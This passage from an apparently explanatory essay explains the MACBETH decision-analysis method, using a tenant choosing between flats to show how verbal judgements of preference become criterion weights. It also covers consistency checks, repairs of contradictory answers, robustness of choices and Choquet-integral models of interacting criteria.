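The second step is the least obvious. The gap from commute down to neutral and the gap from rent down to quiet both include the stretch from commute to quiet. Removing that stretch leaves the gap between quiet and neutral in the first, and the gap between rent and commute in the second. The tenant called both of these smaller gaps "weak", so the second rule alone would not have ordered them. But the answers about the longer gaps imply that the quiet street is worth more than the rent flat's lead over the commute flat.

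The top score therefore cannot be lower than 11. If it is exactly 11, the same steps in reverse show that C cannot exceed 9, A cannot exceed 4 and Q cannot exceed 3, so the only possible solution is 11, 9, 4, 3 and 0. These scores satisfy the remaining conditions too.

| Category | Differences, in points |
|---|---|
| Very weak | area–quiet 1 |
| Weak | rent–commute 2, quiet–neutral 3, area–neutral 4 |
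| Moderate | commute–area 5, commute–quiet 6 |
| Strong | rent–area 7, rent–quiet 8 |
| Very strong | commute–neutral 9 |
| Extreme | rent–neutral 11 |

The thresholds follow from the table. The boundary between "very weak" and "weak" is at 1.5 points, and the next three are at 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5. The boundary between "very strong" and "extreme" can lie anywhere from 9.5 to 10.5. "Weak" therefore covers three points and "very weak" only one, although nobody set these widths in advance.

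Bana e Costa also teaches a more mechanical way to find such scores, which he demonstrates on four options, A to D. The differences between neighbouring options are judged "very weak" (A over B), "moderate" (B over C) and "strong" (C over D), so they start at 1, 3 and 4 points. Adding the first two makes A over C worth 4 points, the same as C over D. But the person called A over C "moderate" and C over D "strong", so C over D must be worth more and is raised to 5. B over D is then worth 8 points and A over D 9, which fits the answers "strong" and "very strong". The scores for A, B, C and D are therefore 9, 8, 5 and 0.

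For the flats, the steps between neighbours start at 2, 3, 1 and 2 points, which puts the rent flat at 8. The other answers then force the step from commute to area up to 5 and the step from quiet to neutral up to 3. These three extra points bring the rent flat to 11.

Two differences in the same category can end up with quite different sizes. In an example from the 2013 article, five options score 10, 7, 5, 1 and 0. The second option is "very weakly" better than the third, and the fourth is "very weakly" better than the fifth, but the first of these steps is worth 2 points and the second only 1. This is because of another overlap. The person judged the second option's lead over the fourth "strong" and the third option's lead over the fifth only "moderate". Both leads include the step from the third option to the fourth, so the step from the second to the third has to be larger than the step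 from the fourth to the fifth.

Bana e Costa and colleagues ask whether it is legitimate to offer someone a scale that supposedly reconciles all their judgements if that person has no idea how the method produced it. They say the procedure for calculating the scale by hand was developed to answer this objection, since a facilitator can explain it on a small matrix. This seems a fair answer for four criteria, where the tenant could follow the five steps above on paper. With ten criteria and dozens of answers, few people would trace the result back to what they said, and most would have to trust that the large calculation works like the small one.

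### From scores to weights

The scores 11, 9, 4, 3 and 0 form the basic MACBETH scale. Each swing profile's score is proportional to the weight of its criterion, because the neutral profile is at 0 and the swing profile for criterion *j* has an overall value of 100wⱼ. The weights must sum to 1, so each weight is the corresponding score divided by the total, 11 + 9 + 4 + 3 = 27.

| Criterion | Basic score | Weight |
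|---|---|---|
| Rent | 11 | 40.7% |
| Commute | 9 | 33.3% |
| Floor area | 4 | 14.8% |
| Noise | 3 | 11.1% |

The total of 27 is the basic score of a flat that is good on all four criteria. This flat was not among the five that the tenant compared, so its score comes from the additive model, which assumes that the four improvements together are worth the sum of their separate values. If a short commute and a quiet street were worth less together than the sum of their separate values, the weights obtained by dividing by 27 would not show it.

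To score options, the M-MACBETH program stretches and shifts the basic scale until the two reference levels are at 0 and 100. The scale for weights can only be stretched, because adding a constant to every swing profile's score would change the ratios between the weights.

The two flats from the first calculation can now be scored with weights from the tenant's own answers. Flat A has values of 75, 0, 50 and 100 on the four criteria, and Flat B has 25, 100, 75 and 0.

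| | Rent | Commute | Area | Noise | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 30.6 | 0 | 7.4 | 11.1 | 49.1 |
| Flat B | 10.2 | 33.3 | 11.1 | 0 | 54.6 |

Flat B wins by 5.6 points. Partly by luck, the illustrative weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 gave almost the same result, 55 against 50, even though they contradicted several of the tenant's answers. The answers also imply that the tenant prefers a quiet flat near work at 1,200 euros to a noisy one far away at 900, with both at 50 square metres. The new weights reflect this preference, giving the quiet flat 44.4 points and the noisy one 40.7, while the illustrative weights give both 40.

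The climate group in Rio accepted weights of 40 per cent for lower emissions, 33.33 per cent for a fairer spread of prosperity and 26.67 per cent for innovation, a ratio of 6 to 5 to 4. The programme would give exactly these weights if the three swings were "extreme", "very strong" and "strong" compared with the status quo, the difference between neighbouring swings were "very weak", and the difference between the first and last were "weak". In such a matrix, every difference can equal its own category number. Bana e Costa and colleagues designed the programme to produce the category numbers wherever the answers permit it.

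Sometimes several sets of scores share the lowest possible top score, and MACBETH then proposes their average. Suppose the tenant cared only about rent and commuting, called the cut in rent "extreme", and otherwise only ranked the commute flat between the rent flat and the neutral one. The rent flat would score 6, and the commute flat could score anything from 1 to 5. The average commute score is 3, which gives weights of 67 per cent for rent and 33 per cent for commuting. The weights depend heavily on this averaging, since a commute score of 1 would have given 86 and 14 per cent, and a score of 5 would have given 55 and 45. The tenant's full matrix needs no averaging, because only one set of scores has the lowest possible top score of 11.

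### What minimising the top score does

The conditions alone never determine a single set of scores. For example, doubling all the scores still satisfies every condition. The programme therefore minimises the top score, which rules out such doubling. This does not affect the weights, because dividing the scores by their total would cancel the doubling anyway.

It also affects the proportions between the scores, and therefore the weights. Scores of 13, 11, 5, 4 and 0 also fit all ten of the tenant's answers, with the same margins, and would give weights of 39.4, 33.3, 15.2 and 12.1 per cent. Nothing the tenant said favours 11, 9, 4, 3 and 0 over these scores, and the programme selects that set only because its top score is 11 rather than 13.

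Bana e Costa and colleagues justify the choice by saying that minimising the largest difference amounts to minimising the sum of all the differences, which helps to keep the differences within each category close together. With three profiles the two aims are equivalent, because the two smaller differences add up to the largest. With more profiles the equivalence is only approximate, because the sum also depends on the scores in the middle. In the flat example both aims lead to the same scores, whose ten differences sum to 56. Keeping differences in the same category close together is sensible, since people who use the same word twice probably have similar sizes in mind. But this is an assumption, and the tenant never said that two "weak" differences were nearly equal.

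Minimising the top score also keeps differences small, so the programme puts a hesitant answer in the lowest of its categories that the other answers allow. If the tenant had said "very weak or weak" for area over quiet, the scores would still be 11, 9, 4, 3 and 0, exactly as for a plain "very weak". A plain "weak" would have produced 16, 13, 6, 4 and 0. That would change the weights only slightly, raising area's from 14.8 to 15.4 per cent and lowering quiet's from 11.1 to 10.3. The programme doesn't provide a result between the two, though someone who hesitates between two words might expect one.

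The one-point margin between neighbouring categories is another convention. Multiplying every number in the conditions by the same factor would leave the weights unchanged, but changing the margin alone would change them. Suppose neighbouring categories had to be only a tenth of a point apart, while a "very weak" difference still had to be worth at least 1 point, a "weak" one at least 2, and so on. The lowest possible scores would then be 8.3, 6.3, 3.1, 2.1 and 0, with weights of 41.9, 31.8, 15.7 and 10.6 per cent. The weight of commute would fall by one and a half percentage points, although the tenant's answers were the same. Flat B would still beat Flat A, by 54.0 to 49.9, but if two flats were closer, the size of the margin, which the tenant has never heard of, could decide which one came first.

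### How the decision maker reviews the result

Because of these conventions, the developers regard the programme's output as a proposal. The conditions only guarantee that differences in a stronger category are larger than those in a weaker one, while an interval scale also needs the right proportions between differences. In the 2013 article, Bana e Costa and colleagues call the information in the verbal answers "pre-cardinal". In their account, the basic scale becomes an interval scale only after the person has compared the gaps between scores on a graph and adjusted any that look wrong.

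For the tenant, this would mean asking, for example, whether the commute flat's 5-point lead over the area flat is really two and a half times as large as the rent flat's 2-point lead over the commute flat. The answers in the matrix imply only that it is larger. The tenant could also be asked whether 20 square metres of extra space is worth a third more than quiet, as the scores of 4 and 3 imply. Morton recommends the same kind of check for scores that come from numerical questions. If a house in the middle zone of a city scores 67 on closeness, between 0 for the outer zone and 100 for the centre, then moving from the outer zone to the middle should feel twice as good as moving from the middle to the centre.

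Suppose the tenant looks at the graph and decides that the scores for area and noise, 4 and 3, should be closer together. Lowering the area score to 3.5 keeps all the differences in the right order, so the change is compatible with every answer. M-MACBETH shows how far each score can move before it breaks that order. The total falls to 26.5, and the weights become 41.5 per cent for rent, 34.0 for commute, 13.2 for area and 11.3 for noise. Changing one score moved all four weights because they have to sum to 1. It is therefore easier to adjust the basic scores first and convert them into weights at the end.

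The tenant can check the same numbers in a more familiar way by converting them to money. If value is linear in rent, 11 points correspond to 300 euros a month, so a quiet street at 3 points is worth about 82 euros a month and the extra 20 square metres about 109. A tenant who would not pay 82 euros for quiet has a reason to go back to the matrix. Morton warns that people may also object to a weight because they read it as importance ("how come safety has such a low weight?"), and suggests describing it as the weight of a particular swing.

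The review brings back some of the difficulty that the verbal questions were meant to avoid. The tenant does not have to produce numbers, but judging whether one gap is two and a half times another requires much the same sense of proportion. Checking a number is probably easier than producing one, and the graph helps. But a tenant with no clear sense of these proportions may accept whatever the screen shows, and the final weights will then depend as much on the minimised top score and the one-point margins as on the tenant's preferences.

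## How inconsistent answers are found and repaired

The tenant's ten answers happened to be consistent. If they had not been, the tenant would have got no weights, so the M-MACBETH program tests the judgements for consistency after each new answer.

### Contradictions about order and about size

Some answers don't even allow a ranking. If the tenant prefers the rent flat to the commute flat, the commute flat to the area flat, and the area flat to the rent flat, the preferences form a cycle. The rent flat would have to score higher than itself, and M-MACBETH displays the message "no ranking".

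The same message appears if the tenant sees no difference between the area flat and the quiet flat, and none between the quiet flat and the neutral one, but finds the area flat better than the neutral one. People can give such answers honestly, since two differences too small to notice may add up to a noticeable one. But flats judged no different must get equal scores, so the tenant has to call one of the small differences "very weak" or accept that the area flat is no better than the neutral one.

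Other answers produce a clear ranking but contradict each other about the size of the differences, and the program then reports an "inconsistent judgement". Sometimes this is easy to see because the category falls from left to right along a row of the matrix, as it would if the tenant called the rent flat's lead over the commute flat "moderate" but its lead over the area flat only "weak".

Bana e Costa and colleagues describe the tests in the order in which the program runs them.

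1. The program looks for a profile that the person has not preferred to any other, puts it at the bottom, and repeats the search among the rest. If every remaining profile beats another remaining one, there must be a cycle, because anyone who keeps moving from a profile to one that it beats will eventually come back to a profile already visited.
2. It then checks whether the "no difference" answers fit the ranking. If the person has compared every pair, the pattern of the matrix is enough to settle this. If some comparisons are missing, a small linear programme looks for scores in the right order.
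3. Finally, it checks whether any scores and category thresholds satisfy all the answers about size. These are essentially the same conditions as in the programme that produces the weights, but here the only question is whether a solution exists.

### A contradiction between four answers

Contradictions are hardest to notice when every row and column looks sensible. Bana e Costa and colleagues work through one such case with four unnamed elements. If we treat the fourth as the neutral profile, the case could come from a second tenant who cares only about rent, commute and floor area and has given five answers.

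| | Commute | Area | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rent** | very weak | strong | not yet asked |
| **Commute** | | weak | moderate |
| **Area** | | | weak |

Let R, C and A be the scores of the three swing profiles, with the neutral profile at 0. Two comparisons between categories collide:

- "Strong" exceeds "moderate", so R − A > C, which means that R > C + A.
- "Weak" exceeds "very weak", so A > R − C, which means that C + A > R.

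In an additive model, the first line implies that the lower rent is worth more than the shorter commute and the extra space together, and the second implies that it is worth less. The tenant never said either of these things, but each follows from a pair of answers that seems consistent by itself.

In the published case, the last judgement compares the second element with the fourth, which in this example means commute against neutral. The first four answers are consistent, so the warning appears only with the fifth. Any of the four answers in the two inequalities could be wrong, not only the fifth. Changing the answer for commute against area would not help, because it appears in neither inequality.

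The contradiction concerns only the tenant's judgements of the distances between four flats. No scale could represent those judgements, with or without an additive model, so the contradiction also isn't a sign that the criteria interact. For the same reason, a consistent matrix is no evidence that the criteria can be added.

### How the program finds the answers responsible

With three criteria, a person could find the contradiction by hand. Doing so for a matrix of 55 answers would be very laborious, so the program uses a theorem of the alternative, a result about systems of inequalities. According to this theorem, either some set of numbers satisfies all the inequalities or, if none does, one can multiply some of the inequalities by positive numbers and add them up to get an impossible statement, such as "0 is greater than 0". The two cases can't both hold. Every inconsistent matrix therefore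 has a proof of its inconsistency, and the answers used in that proof are the ones to look at.

The second tenant's answers, together with the conditions that keep the thresholds in order, give 16 inequalities, four of which are enough for a proof. As before, s₂ is the boundary between "very weak" and "weak", and s₄ is the boundary between "moderate" and "strong".

| Answer | Inequality |
|---|---|
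| Rent–commute is "very weak" | R − C < s₂ |
| Area–neutral is "weak" | s₂ < A |
| Commute–neutral is "moderate" | C < s₄ |
| Rent–area is "strong" | s₄ < R − A |

The left-hand sides and the right-hand sides both add up to R + s₂ + s₄, so the sum would have to be smaller than itself.

The proof also shows which way each answer would have to move. If the proof uses the upper limit of an answer's category, as it does for rent–commute and commute–neutral, only a higher category could help. If it uses the lower limit, as it does for the other two answers, only a lower category could help.

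A larger matrix can contain several contradictions. The program therefore takes each limit in turn and looks for a proof of contradiction that uses it. If none exists for either limit of an answer, that answer plays no part in any contradiction. For the remaining answers, the program tries every one-category change in the useful direction, retesting the whole matrix each time. If no single change works, it tries all combinations of two, and so on. Moving one answer by two categories counts as two changes. The program lists every repair of the smallest size, if that size is at most five changes. The 1994 software also suggested changes, but it used a rule of thumb that could miss the smallest repair.

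### What the different repairs mean

For the second tenant, the program finds four repairs, each moving one answer by one category. The weights below come from solving the linear programme after each repair. The last column shows Flat B's lead over Flat A when noise is left out.

| Repair | Rent | Commute | Area | Flat B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent–area from "strong" to "moderate" | 45.5% | 36.4% | 18.2% | 18.2 points |
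| Commute–neutral from "moderate" to "strong" | 47.1% | 35.3% | 17.6% | 16.2 points |
| Area–neutral from "weak" to "very weak" | 54.5% | 36.4% | 9.1% | 11.4 points |
| Rent–commute from "very weak" to "weak" | 53.8% | 30.8% | 15.4% | 7.7 points |

All four repairs are equally small, but they don't all lead to the same weights. The top two remove the inequality R > C + A and keep the other, so the shorter commute and the extra space together outweigh the lower rent. The bottom two keep R > C + A and remove the other, so the lower rent outweighs the shorter commute and the extra space together. Area's weight is twice as large after the first repair as after the third.

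A facilitator could use this to avoid a discussion about words by asking the tenant to choose between a flat at 900 euros, 45 minutes from work and with 50 square metres, and one at 1,200 euros, 20 minutes from work and with 70 square metres. A tenant who prefers the cheaper flat should look at the bottom two repairs, and one who prefers the other flat should look at the top two. This question relies on the additive model, unlike the contradiction. Flat B beats Flat A under every repair, so if those were the only two flats available, the tenant could choose Flat B without resolving the contradiction.

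Bana e Costa and colleagues also give a case that needs at least two category changes and has six possible repairs. The second tenant would face such a case if they called rent–area "very strong" and area–neutral "moderate" and kept their other answers. The answers in each of the two conflicting comparisons would then be two categories apart, so a single one-category change couldn't remove either conflict. To remove one, the tenant could move either of its two answers by two categories, or move both by one category towards each other. That gives three repairs for each comparison and six in total.

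Looking for the fewest changes keeps the list of suggestions short, but the smallest repair may not be the right one. In the original version of the case, the tenant might have misread the question about commute and neutral and meant "very strong". That answer is consistent with the others, but it is two categories from "moderate", so it would not be among the four suggestions. The tenant should therefore reconsider the flats before looking at the list.

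### The dispute over requiring consistency

Ishizaka and Siraj point out that MACBETH can't calculate any priorities while the answers are inconsistent, whereas the Analytic Hierarchy Process can. MACBETH's developers dropped the compromise scales of their first software once they could locate a contradiction and explain it to the person answering.

Their case for strictness is partly practical. An immediate warning lets people cancel a careless answer and keeps contradictions from piling up until nobody can untangle them. The second tenant illustrates a deeper reason. This tenant has apparently not decided whether the lower rent is worth more than the other two improvements together, and a compromise scale would settle that question without the tenant noticing it.

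Bastos, Longaray and colleagues (2024), in *Applying a Genetic Algorithm to Implement the Fuzzy-MACBETH Method in Decision-Making Processes*, object that people who have changed their first answers to obtain a scale "may feel unsure whether the resulting model is reliable". In a complex problem, it is hard to choose a category even once, and the difference being judged may seem to lie between two categories. A worse possibility is that people stop thinking about the options and accept whichever change removes the warning, which a list of ready-made repairs makes easy. Critics of the Analytic Hierarchy Process have a similar worry about its consistency index, which people can learn to satisfy by adjusting their numbers.

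Bastos and colleagues propose a version of MACBETH that keeps the first answers unchanged. Each word stands for a range of values that overlaps with its neighbours, so "moderate" runs from 2 to 4 and "strong" from 3 to 5. A difference in a higher category only has to be at least as large as one in a lower category, without the usual margin. A genetic algorithm searches for a scale by repeatedly recombining and randomly altering trial solutions. They tested it on two matrices that people had needed to revise under ordinary MACBETH.

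Both matrices contain the same kind of four-answer conflict as the second tenant's, so no algorithm can produce a scale that satisfies all the answers. The published scores therefore contradict some of them. In one matrix, with five options, the person had judged the second option "very weakly" better than the third and the fourth "weakly" better than the fifth, but the new scale makes both differences 18.54 points. It also makes a "strong" difference and a "moderate" one the same size, 53.88 points. The other matrix, from a study of textile companies in southern Brazil, concerns how far a company's products differ from those of its competitors. Its new scale makes one "very strong" difference 55.50 points and one "strong" difference 56.69, which reverses the order of the two answers.

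The person doesn't have to change any answers, but the scale still departs from some of them, and the algorithm chooses which. This may not matter much in practice, since Bastos and colleagues found that their overall assessments of three textile companies agreed with the original ones. Still, this approach seems a poor compromise if the aim is to represent what the person thinks.

Ordinary MACBETH already has a better remedy for someone who can't decide between two words, because it accepts hesitant answers. If the second tenant says "very weak or weak" for rent against commute, the condition A > R − C disappears and the answers become consistent. The tenant doesn't have to call the first answer a mistake, and the hesitation stays visible in the matrix. However, only R > C + A is left, which settles the underlying question, and the tenant should know that.

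There is little evidence about how often people revise their judgements. Bana e Costa and colleagues write that cases needing more than two one-category changes are "almost non-existent" in practice, mainly because the program reports each contradiction as soon as it arises. This is believable, but they give no counts, and their statement is about the size of the repairs, so it could be true even if a person made a dozen small ones in one interview. In the textile study, which had eleven criteria, Bastos and colleagues single out one matrix that the participants had to revise.

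People probably contradict themselves fairly often when nothing stops them. In the coffee-shop experiment by Ishizaka and Siraj, 45 users of the Analytic Hierarchy Process reported their inconsistency, and only 8 of them met the method's usual standard for consistency. Inconsistency had no significant relationship with how helpful the method was. That standard applies to ratios, so the figure can't be applied to MACBETH.

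None of this shows whether revised answers are closer to people's preferences than the original ones. Researchers could test this by repeating the questions whose answers people changed a week later, without showing the earlier answers or any warnings. If people mostly gave their revised answers again, the warning would have helped them to think, but if they went back to their first answers, they had probably changed them only to satisfy the program.

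## What the answers leave undetermined

Even when the tenant's answers are consistent, many sets of weights fit them, and the programme proposes only one. For some pairs of flats, every set that fits leads to the same choice, but for others the choice depends on which set the programme proposes.

### Ties and intervals

*On the mathematical foundation of MACBETH* (Bana e Costa, de Corte and Vansnick, 2005) gives a matrix of six elements in which several scales share the lowest possible top score, because one of the other scores can lie anywhere from 6 to 7. MACBETH's averaging rule sets that score to 6.5, although 6.2 would fit the person's judgements equally well. The effect on the weights is usually small. On a scale like the tenant's, where the scores total 27, moving one score by half a point changes its weight by less than two percentage points.

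The scores can vary much more once the top score no longer has to be as low as possible. Fixing the rent flat at 100 and the neutral flat at 0 makes such scales comparable, and the tenant's basic scores for commute, area and quiet become 81.8, 36.4 and 27.3. A score's free interval is the range within which it can move if the other scores may adjust. Its dependent interval is narrower because the other scores must stay fixed.

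| Swing profile | Rescaled basic score | Dependent interval | Free interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commute | 81.8 | 72.7 to 90.9 | 66.7 to 100 |
| Area | 36.4 | 27.3 to 40.9 | 0 to 50 |
| Quiet | 27.3 | 18.2 to 36.4 | 0 to 50 |

The published free interval for commute, 66.69 to 99.98, stops just inside the exact limits because the score can approach them but not reach them. The lower limit follows from three of the tenant's conditions: quiet must be worth more than the difference between rent and commute, area more than quiet, and commute more than twice as much as area. Commute must therefore be worth more than twice the difference between rent and commute, so its score must be more than two thirds of the rent score.

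The answers imply that the shorter commute is worth between 200 and 300 euros a month. The programme's figure is 245 euros.

### Which choices are safe

Suppose one flat costs 930 euros, another has the good commute, and both are neutral on everything else. The first has a rent value of 90, so with the programme's weights it scores 36.7 against 33.3 for the second. But basic scores of 25, 23, 8, 7 and 0 also fit all ten answers, with the usual margins between categories. They give weights of 39.7, 36.5, 12.7 and 11.1 per cent, none of which differs from the programme's by much more than three percentage points. With these weights the flat with the good commute scores higher, at 36.5 against 35.7.

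Even Flat B's lead over Flat A is uncertain. Basic scores of 62, 43, 21, 20 and 0 fit the answers too, and they put Flat A ahead by 52.7 to 50.9.

The extreme cases show how far such results can vary. The tenant's conditions reduce to four inequalities, and the weights that satisfy them fill a solid with four corners. The corners themselves are excluded because some strict inequalities become equalities there, but weights arbitrarily close to them are admissible, meaning that they fit every answer.

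| Corner | Rent | Commute | Area | Noise | V(A) | V(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.9% | 28.6% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 53.6 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 3 | 41.7% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 47.9 | 56.3 |
| 4 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 50.0 | 54.2 |

One option's lead over another is a weighted sum, so its highest and lowest values always occur at corners. Flat B's lead therefore ranges from −3.6 to 25 points. With more criteria there may be too many corners to list, but a linear programme can find the largest and smallest lead directly.

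Flat A wins only in a small region near the first corner. If all admissible weights were equally likely, it would win in about 1.7 per cent of cases, while the flat with only the good commute would beat the one at 930 euros in about 32 per cent. The tenant's answers don't imply that the weights are equally likely, so these percentages measure the share of admissible weights that gives each result, not the tenant's probabilities. Still, they suggest that the tenant can be fairly comfortable choosing Flat B but should reconsider the other pair.

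Some conclusions hold for every admissible set of weights, but the size of a lead is a poor guide to which ones do. A flat with a good commute and a quiet street always beats one with only a good rent, although the programme's weights put the two only 3.7 points apart. Flat B's lead over Flat A is larger, at 5.6 points, but some admissible weights reverse it.

If the answers leave open which of the two flats ranks higher, the tenant can compare them directly. A preference for the flat at 930 euros, for example, would rule out every set of weights in which the weight of commute is more than 90 per cent of the weight of rent.

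### Leaving questions out

A reader can hardly tell from the proposed weights how many questions the tenant has answered. The results below come from solving the programme again without some of the tenant's answers.

| Answers used | Rent | Commute | Area | Noise | Free interval for commute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 40.7% | 33.3% | 14.8% | 11.1% | 66.7 to 100 |
| Neighbours and last column (seven) | 42.9% | 33.3% | 14.3% | 9.5% | 50 to 100 |
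| Neighbours only (four) | 42.1% | 31.6% | 15.8% | 10.5% | 50 to 100 |
| Last column (four) and the ranking | 38.9% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 11.1% | 0 to 100 |

With only the last column and the ranking, each weight stays within about two percentage points of its value from the full matrix. But the shorter commute could then be worth almost nothing or almost as much as the lower rent, which someone who looked only at the weights would not notice.

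In a Lisbon master's thesis, *Advancing the use of MACBETH in health settings*, Fernandes (2024) studied missing answers more systematically, for scales within a single criterion. Four options in a known order require six judgements. With six categories available for each judgement, there are 46,656 possible matrices. In 2,548 of them, the categories respect the order of the options along every row and column, and Fernandes counts all of these as consistent. However, some contain the four-answer conflict that stopped the second tenant. Removing those leaves 2,156, or fewer than one in twenty of the possible matrices. The answers a person has already given can therefore considerably narrow the possibilities for a missing one.

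The answers given don't always determine the missing ones. In one of Fernandes's examples, the only missing judgement is the first option's lead over the third, which could be anything from "very weak" to "very strong".

| Missing answer | Second option | Third option |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | 75.0 | 50.0 |
| Weak | 71.4 | 42.9 |
| Moderate | 66.7 | 33.3 |
| Strong | 62.5 | 25.0 |
| Very strong | 60.0 | 20.0 |

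The first option stays at 100 and the fourth at 0. If the person leaves the cell empty, MACBETH proposes the same scale as for the answer "moderate". The two middle options' scores differ from that proposal by an average of 7.17 points across the five possible answers. If the four options were three swing profiles and a neutral one, the third criterion's weight would be 22 per cent after the answer "very weak" and 11 per cent after "very strong".

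Three missing answers can leave the scores less uncertain than one missing answer does. Fernandes used a real case from EURO-HEALTHY, a European project on population health, in which experts judged spending on care for the elderly at 0, 0.8, 1.5 and 2.3 per cent of national income. The experts compared only neighbouring levels. One expert called the successive improvements "strong", "moderate" and "weak", and left the other three comparisons blank. Across all the ways of filling in these blanks, the score for 0.8 per cent ranges from 41.7 to 54.5 and the score for 1.5 per cent from 75.0 to 81.8. On average, they differ from the scores MACBETH proposes by 3.96 and 1.69 points respectively.

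An interviewer with little time would therefore want to know which question would narrow the weights most. Fernandes leaves this, and the best number of questions, to future research. In the tenant's case, at least, the long comparisons are worth making. Adding the last column to the four neighbouring pairs does not narrow the free interval for commute, but the three remaining answers raise its lower limit from 50 to 66.7.

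### What simulations have tested

Simulations can show how often rough information about weights leads to the right choice, because the researcher knows the "true" weights. In *Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems*, Lakmayer and Danielson (2025) drew such weights at random and gave several methods either the ranking alone or the ranking with strengths of preference. They counted a hit when a method chose the option that was best under the true weights.

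Most of the methods were formulas that turn a ranking into numbers. The rank sum formula gives four criteria weights in the ratio 4 to 3 to 2 to 1, the same illustrative weights as in the first flat calculation. The sum reciprocal formula gives the criterion ranked *i* among *N* a weight proportional to 1/i + (N + 1 − i)/N, which for the tenant's ranking comes to 43.6, 27.3, 18.2 and 10.9 per cent. Although both formulas start from the same ranking, Flat B wins with the first and Flat A wins narrowly with the second. Both sets of weights also contradict what the tenant said about the sizes of the differences.

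In the simulations, the sum reciprocal formula was the most robust of the formulas that used only the ranking. Formulas that also used the strength of preferences did better overall. They replace each criterion's rank with its position on a longer scale, so that a wide gap between two criteria represents a strong preference.

This supports the general idea of asking people about differences as well as order, but less strongly than it appears to, because the simulated decision makers never made a mistake. To produce the strengths, Lakmayer and Danielson drew a longer list of weights, sorted it, kept some of the weights and recorded their places in the list. A real person has to judge those places and may do it badly.

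High hit rates are also easy to get in small problems. With three criteria and three options, giving all the weight to the top criterion found the best option in 77.7 to 86.8 per cent of runs, depending on how the true weights were drawn. Making each weight a fifth of the one before it raised this to 84.7 to 92.0 per cent.

Lakmayer and Danielson found that linear programming did poorly, but they used it differently from MACBETH. Their programme gives each option the weights that maximise its value, then chooses the option with the highest value. Applied to the tenant's answers, it would compare Flat A's 53.6 at the first corner with Flat B's 62.5 at the second, so the two flats would be judged by different weights. MACBETH's programme finds one set of weights and applies it to every option, so their result doesn't show how well MACBETH's programme works.

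An earlier study, *The CAR Method for Using Preference Strength in Multi-criteria Decision Making* (Danielson and Ekenberg, 2016), compared weights derived from a ranking with preference strengths against the Analytic Hierarchy Process and SMART, a family of methods in which people assign points to criteria. It mentions MACBETH as a related approach but leaves it out of the comparison. Neither study tests MACBETH weighting. A simulation that did would have to generate both weights and category boundaries, turn each difference into a word, add errors, and run the programme on the resulting matrix. Its results would depend on assumptions about how people use words such as "weak" and "strong".

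### When the criteria interact

All these calculations assume that improvements on different criteria can be added. The standard weighting questions can't test this assumption, because each profile in them is good on at most one criterion. *The Choquet integral for the aggregation of interval scales* (Labreuche and Grabisch, 2003) therefore extends the questions to profiles that are good on any combination of criteria.

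The interviewer could test the additive model by asking the tenant how much better a quiet street makes a flat 45 minutes from work, and then asking the same about a flat 20 minutes away. If the tenant calls the first improvement "weak" and the second "moderate", the value of quiet depends on the commute and the additive model fails. Two answers of "weak" would be less conclusive, because differences of quite different sizes can fall in the same category.

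Suppose the test fails because a tenant who gets home early has more time to enjoy the quiet. On the basic scale, the short commute alone is worth 9 points and the quiet street alone 3, but together they are worth 15 instead of 12. The Choquet integral is a formula that can use all three judgements. If only these two criteria matter, it gives the combination a weight of 100 per cent, the commute alone 60 per cent (9 out of 15) and the quiet alone 20 per cent (3 out of 15).

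Take a flat with a commute value of 100 and a noise value of 50. Both criteria reach 50, so the flat earns those 50 points in full. Only commute reaches the remaining 50 points, so they count at 60 per cent, the value of being good on commute alone, and add 30 for a total of 80. An additive model based on the single improvements would weight commute at 75 per cent and noise at 25 per cent, giving the flat 87.5. With more criteria, the same procedure takes the option's values from lowest to highest and multiplies each increase, starting from zero, by the value of being good on only the criteria that reach that level.

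Labreuche and Grabisch show that, under certain conditions, the Choquet integral is the only formula that fits judgements of this kind. One condition is that shifting or stretching all the value scales in the same way must not change the preferences they represent.

Lopes, Bana e Costa and colleagues (2013), in *Using MACBETH with the Choquet Integral Fundamentals to Model Interdependencies*, worked through a case with risk managers at ALSTOM Power, which builds power plants. The managers judged injuries on building sites by number (none, three or ten) and severity, from first aid to death. They called the difference between ten first-aid incidents and none "moderate or strong", but the difference between ten deaths and none "extreme". The reduction in number was the same in both comparisons, so its value depended on severity.

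Lopes and colleagues placed all the combinations in a single matrix. The matrix had nine different levels, because severity makes no difference when nobody is hurt. After rescaling, the scores for the extreme combinations were as follows.

| Number of injuries | First aid | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Ten | 39/45, or about 0.87 | 0 |

Reducing the number of injuries from ten to none is worth 1 if the injuries are deaths and about 0.13 if they need only first aid. The average of these two values, 17/30, is the Shapley value of the number of injuries, which takes the place of a weight. Severity's Shapley value is 13/30. The interaction between the two criteria is the value of both improvements together minus the value of each alone, or 1 − 1 − 39/45 = −39/45. It is negative because the two improvements together are worth less than the sum of their separate values, since milder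 injuries add nothing once nobody is hurt.

The Shapley and interaction values also make a simpler model possible when there are more than two criteria. If only pairs interact, an option's overall value is

V = Σ sᵢvᵢ − ½ Σ Iᵢⱼ|vᵢ − vⱼ|,

where sᵢ is the Shapley value of criterion *i*, Iᵢⱼ is the interaction between criteria *i* and *j*, and the second sum runs over all pairs. When all the interactions are zero, this is the ordinary additive model with the Shapley values as weights.

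Modelling interactions between criteria makes the interview longer. Four criteria give 16 combinations of good and neutral levels, and so 120 possible comparisons instead of 10. The general Choquet integral requires 14 values for four criteria and 1,022 for ten. The version that includes only interactions between pairs has 10 parameters for four criteria and 55 for ten, which is more manageable but still a lot to ask about.

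To save effort, earlier researchers asked about each criterion separately and then about combinations. Lopes and colleagues object that, if criteria interact, a person can't judge one without knowing the levels of the others. They found a contradiction in one such study, by Clivillé and colleagues (2007). The step from neutral to a less than good delivery delay was "extreme" in the first matrix, but the larger step from neutral to good was only "weak" in the second. The software checks each matrix separately, so it could not have caught this.

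Unlike the additive model, the Choquet integral also compares values on different criteria directly, through the term |vᵢ − vⱼ|, so a 50 for noise has to be as satisfying as a 50 for commuting. In the additive model, the tenant can change the good level of rent and recalculate the weights without affecting any ranking. In a Choquet model, the same change can alter the ranking even after all the parameters have been recalculated, because it changes which rent values count as equal to values on other criteria.

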